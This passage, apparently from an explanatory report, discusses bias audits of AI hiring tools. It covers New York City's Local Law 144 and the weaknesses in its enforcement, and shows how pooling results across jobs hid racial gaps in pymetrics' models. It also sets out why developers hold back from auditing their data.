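New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city department that enforces the law, says that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. None of these conditions requires the tool to do well in its audit. Enforcement began in July 2023.

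The auditor compares selection rates and doesn't have to look at the training data. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the published results must include impact ratios by sex, race, and the two combined. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, like the 70% in the earlier hiring example. The auditor must also report where the data came from and how many people's sex or race was unknown.

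Like any output audit, this test can't show what caused a gap. It also doesn't check whether the tool is equally good at recognising qualified women and qualified men.

The rules on missing information also limit what the audits can find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors may not use inferred gender, so people who didn't state theirs are left out of the comparison. This avoids errors from guessing gender from names, but the remaining applicants may not be typical. Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that this can exclude some of the people the law should protect. The law doesn't limit how old the data can be. Because older data can misrepresent a tool's current effects, the same paper recommends limiting audits to data from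 the past 12 months.

The evidence on compliance is discouraging but hard to interpret. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers the software they use. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without these documents is exempt or ignoring the law.

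In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the companies' audits, their data and methods, the independence of the companies' auditors, and publication. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain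 to the employer.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, though their account also includes the city's response.

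### How a tool can pass overall and fail job by job

A tool can pass a bias audit even if it treats women or men badly in particular jobs. For example, the résumé experiments showed that a bias against women in some occupations can cancel out a bias against men in others.

The gaps don't have to point in opposite directions. In this invented example, women do worse in both jobs.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's rate / men's rate |
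|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Engineer | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Overall, the tool recommends a larger share of women than men because most of the women applied for the job where it recommends more people. An auditor who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the tool favours women.

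Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling results across jobs had hidden racial gaps at pymetrics. Across all jobs, the company's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That passes the US guideline of 0.8, and the company's researchers had earlier reported that no group fell below it. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8, with a statistically significant gap, in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%). Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by Bommasani and colleagues, estimates that equal recommendation rates would have moved about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people to the next stage.

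The same analysis found little evidence of a gender gap. The models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men overall. When each position was analysed separately, women were at a disadvantage in 17 (1.75%) and men in one. Those 17 positions received only 0.56% of women's applications. Pooling the positions could have hidden a gender gap, but it evidently didn't hide a large one among applicants whose gender was known.

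About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions where Black women were recommended at a significantly lower rate than the most successful combination of race and gender, and at less than 80% of that rate. For Black men, the figure was 35%. Both figures are higher than the 26% for all Black applicants, partly because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the top rate each group is compared with. Still, an audit that compared only women with men would have missed these gaps.

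A data review might have given some warning. To build a model for a job, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of good candidates and random people from its database for comparison. An auditor could have checked who those employees were and whether their game results revealed their race or gender. However, pymetrics said it already tried to remove bias from each model. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics had built the models, so they can't determine whether the gaps came from the choice of employees, the games or the training. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were.

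They recommend that auditors analyse each position separately, and note that New York's guidance appears to let a software company combine data from several employers. Separate analysis means smaller samples, which make real gaps harder to detect. If a tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is statistically significant with 100 applicants of each gender but not with 50. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues found that 136 positions failed the test for Black applicants before they corrected for this, and 82 afterwards.

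### Why developers hold back

The size of modern datasets makes them hard to read in full, but it is a weaker reason for not measuring what they contain. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of a collection that mentions women to within about one percentage point, however large the collection is. Software can also label huge collections, as Girrbach and colleagues showed with web images. Sampling works badly for rare content. If one document in 100,000 contains degrading material about women, a sample of 10,000 will probably include none of it.

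The cost of an audit depends on what the developer already knows about the people in the dataset. Counting them by an existing gender column takes little work, but asking thousands of people for their gender, or paying annotators, is expensive, and a small company may not be able to afford it. Reporting an audit properly costs much less than carrying it out. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine items that every report should include and argues that none requires personal data an institution doesn't already have.

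Privacy is a stronger objection. Applicants may reasonably prefer not to tell a software company their gender or race, and a leak of such records could hurt them. But a company that never collects this information can't find out whether it treats women worse. The EU therefore allows the use of sensitive data under strict conditions, which will make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Companies also want to keep their data from competitors, and disclosure can lead to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. A company can still allow an independent audit without publishing its data. Under its agreement with the university, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from their paper, but it couldn't veto their findings. The agreement also required them to delete the data soon after their access ended,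 so other researchers can't easily check the work.

A developer who looks for bias may find evidence that others can use against it. In the United States, a low impact ratio can be enough to start an investigation, although a 2025 executive order has made it unclear how far the federal government will pursue such cases. As long as audits are voluntary, a company that checks carefully and publishes the results can also look worse than a competitor that never checked. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.
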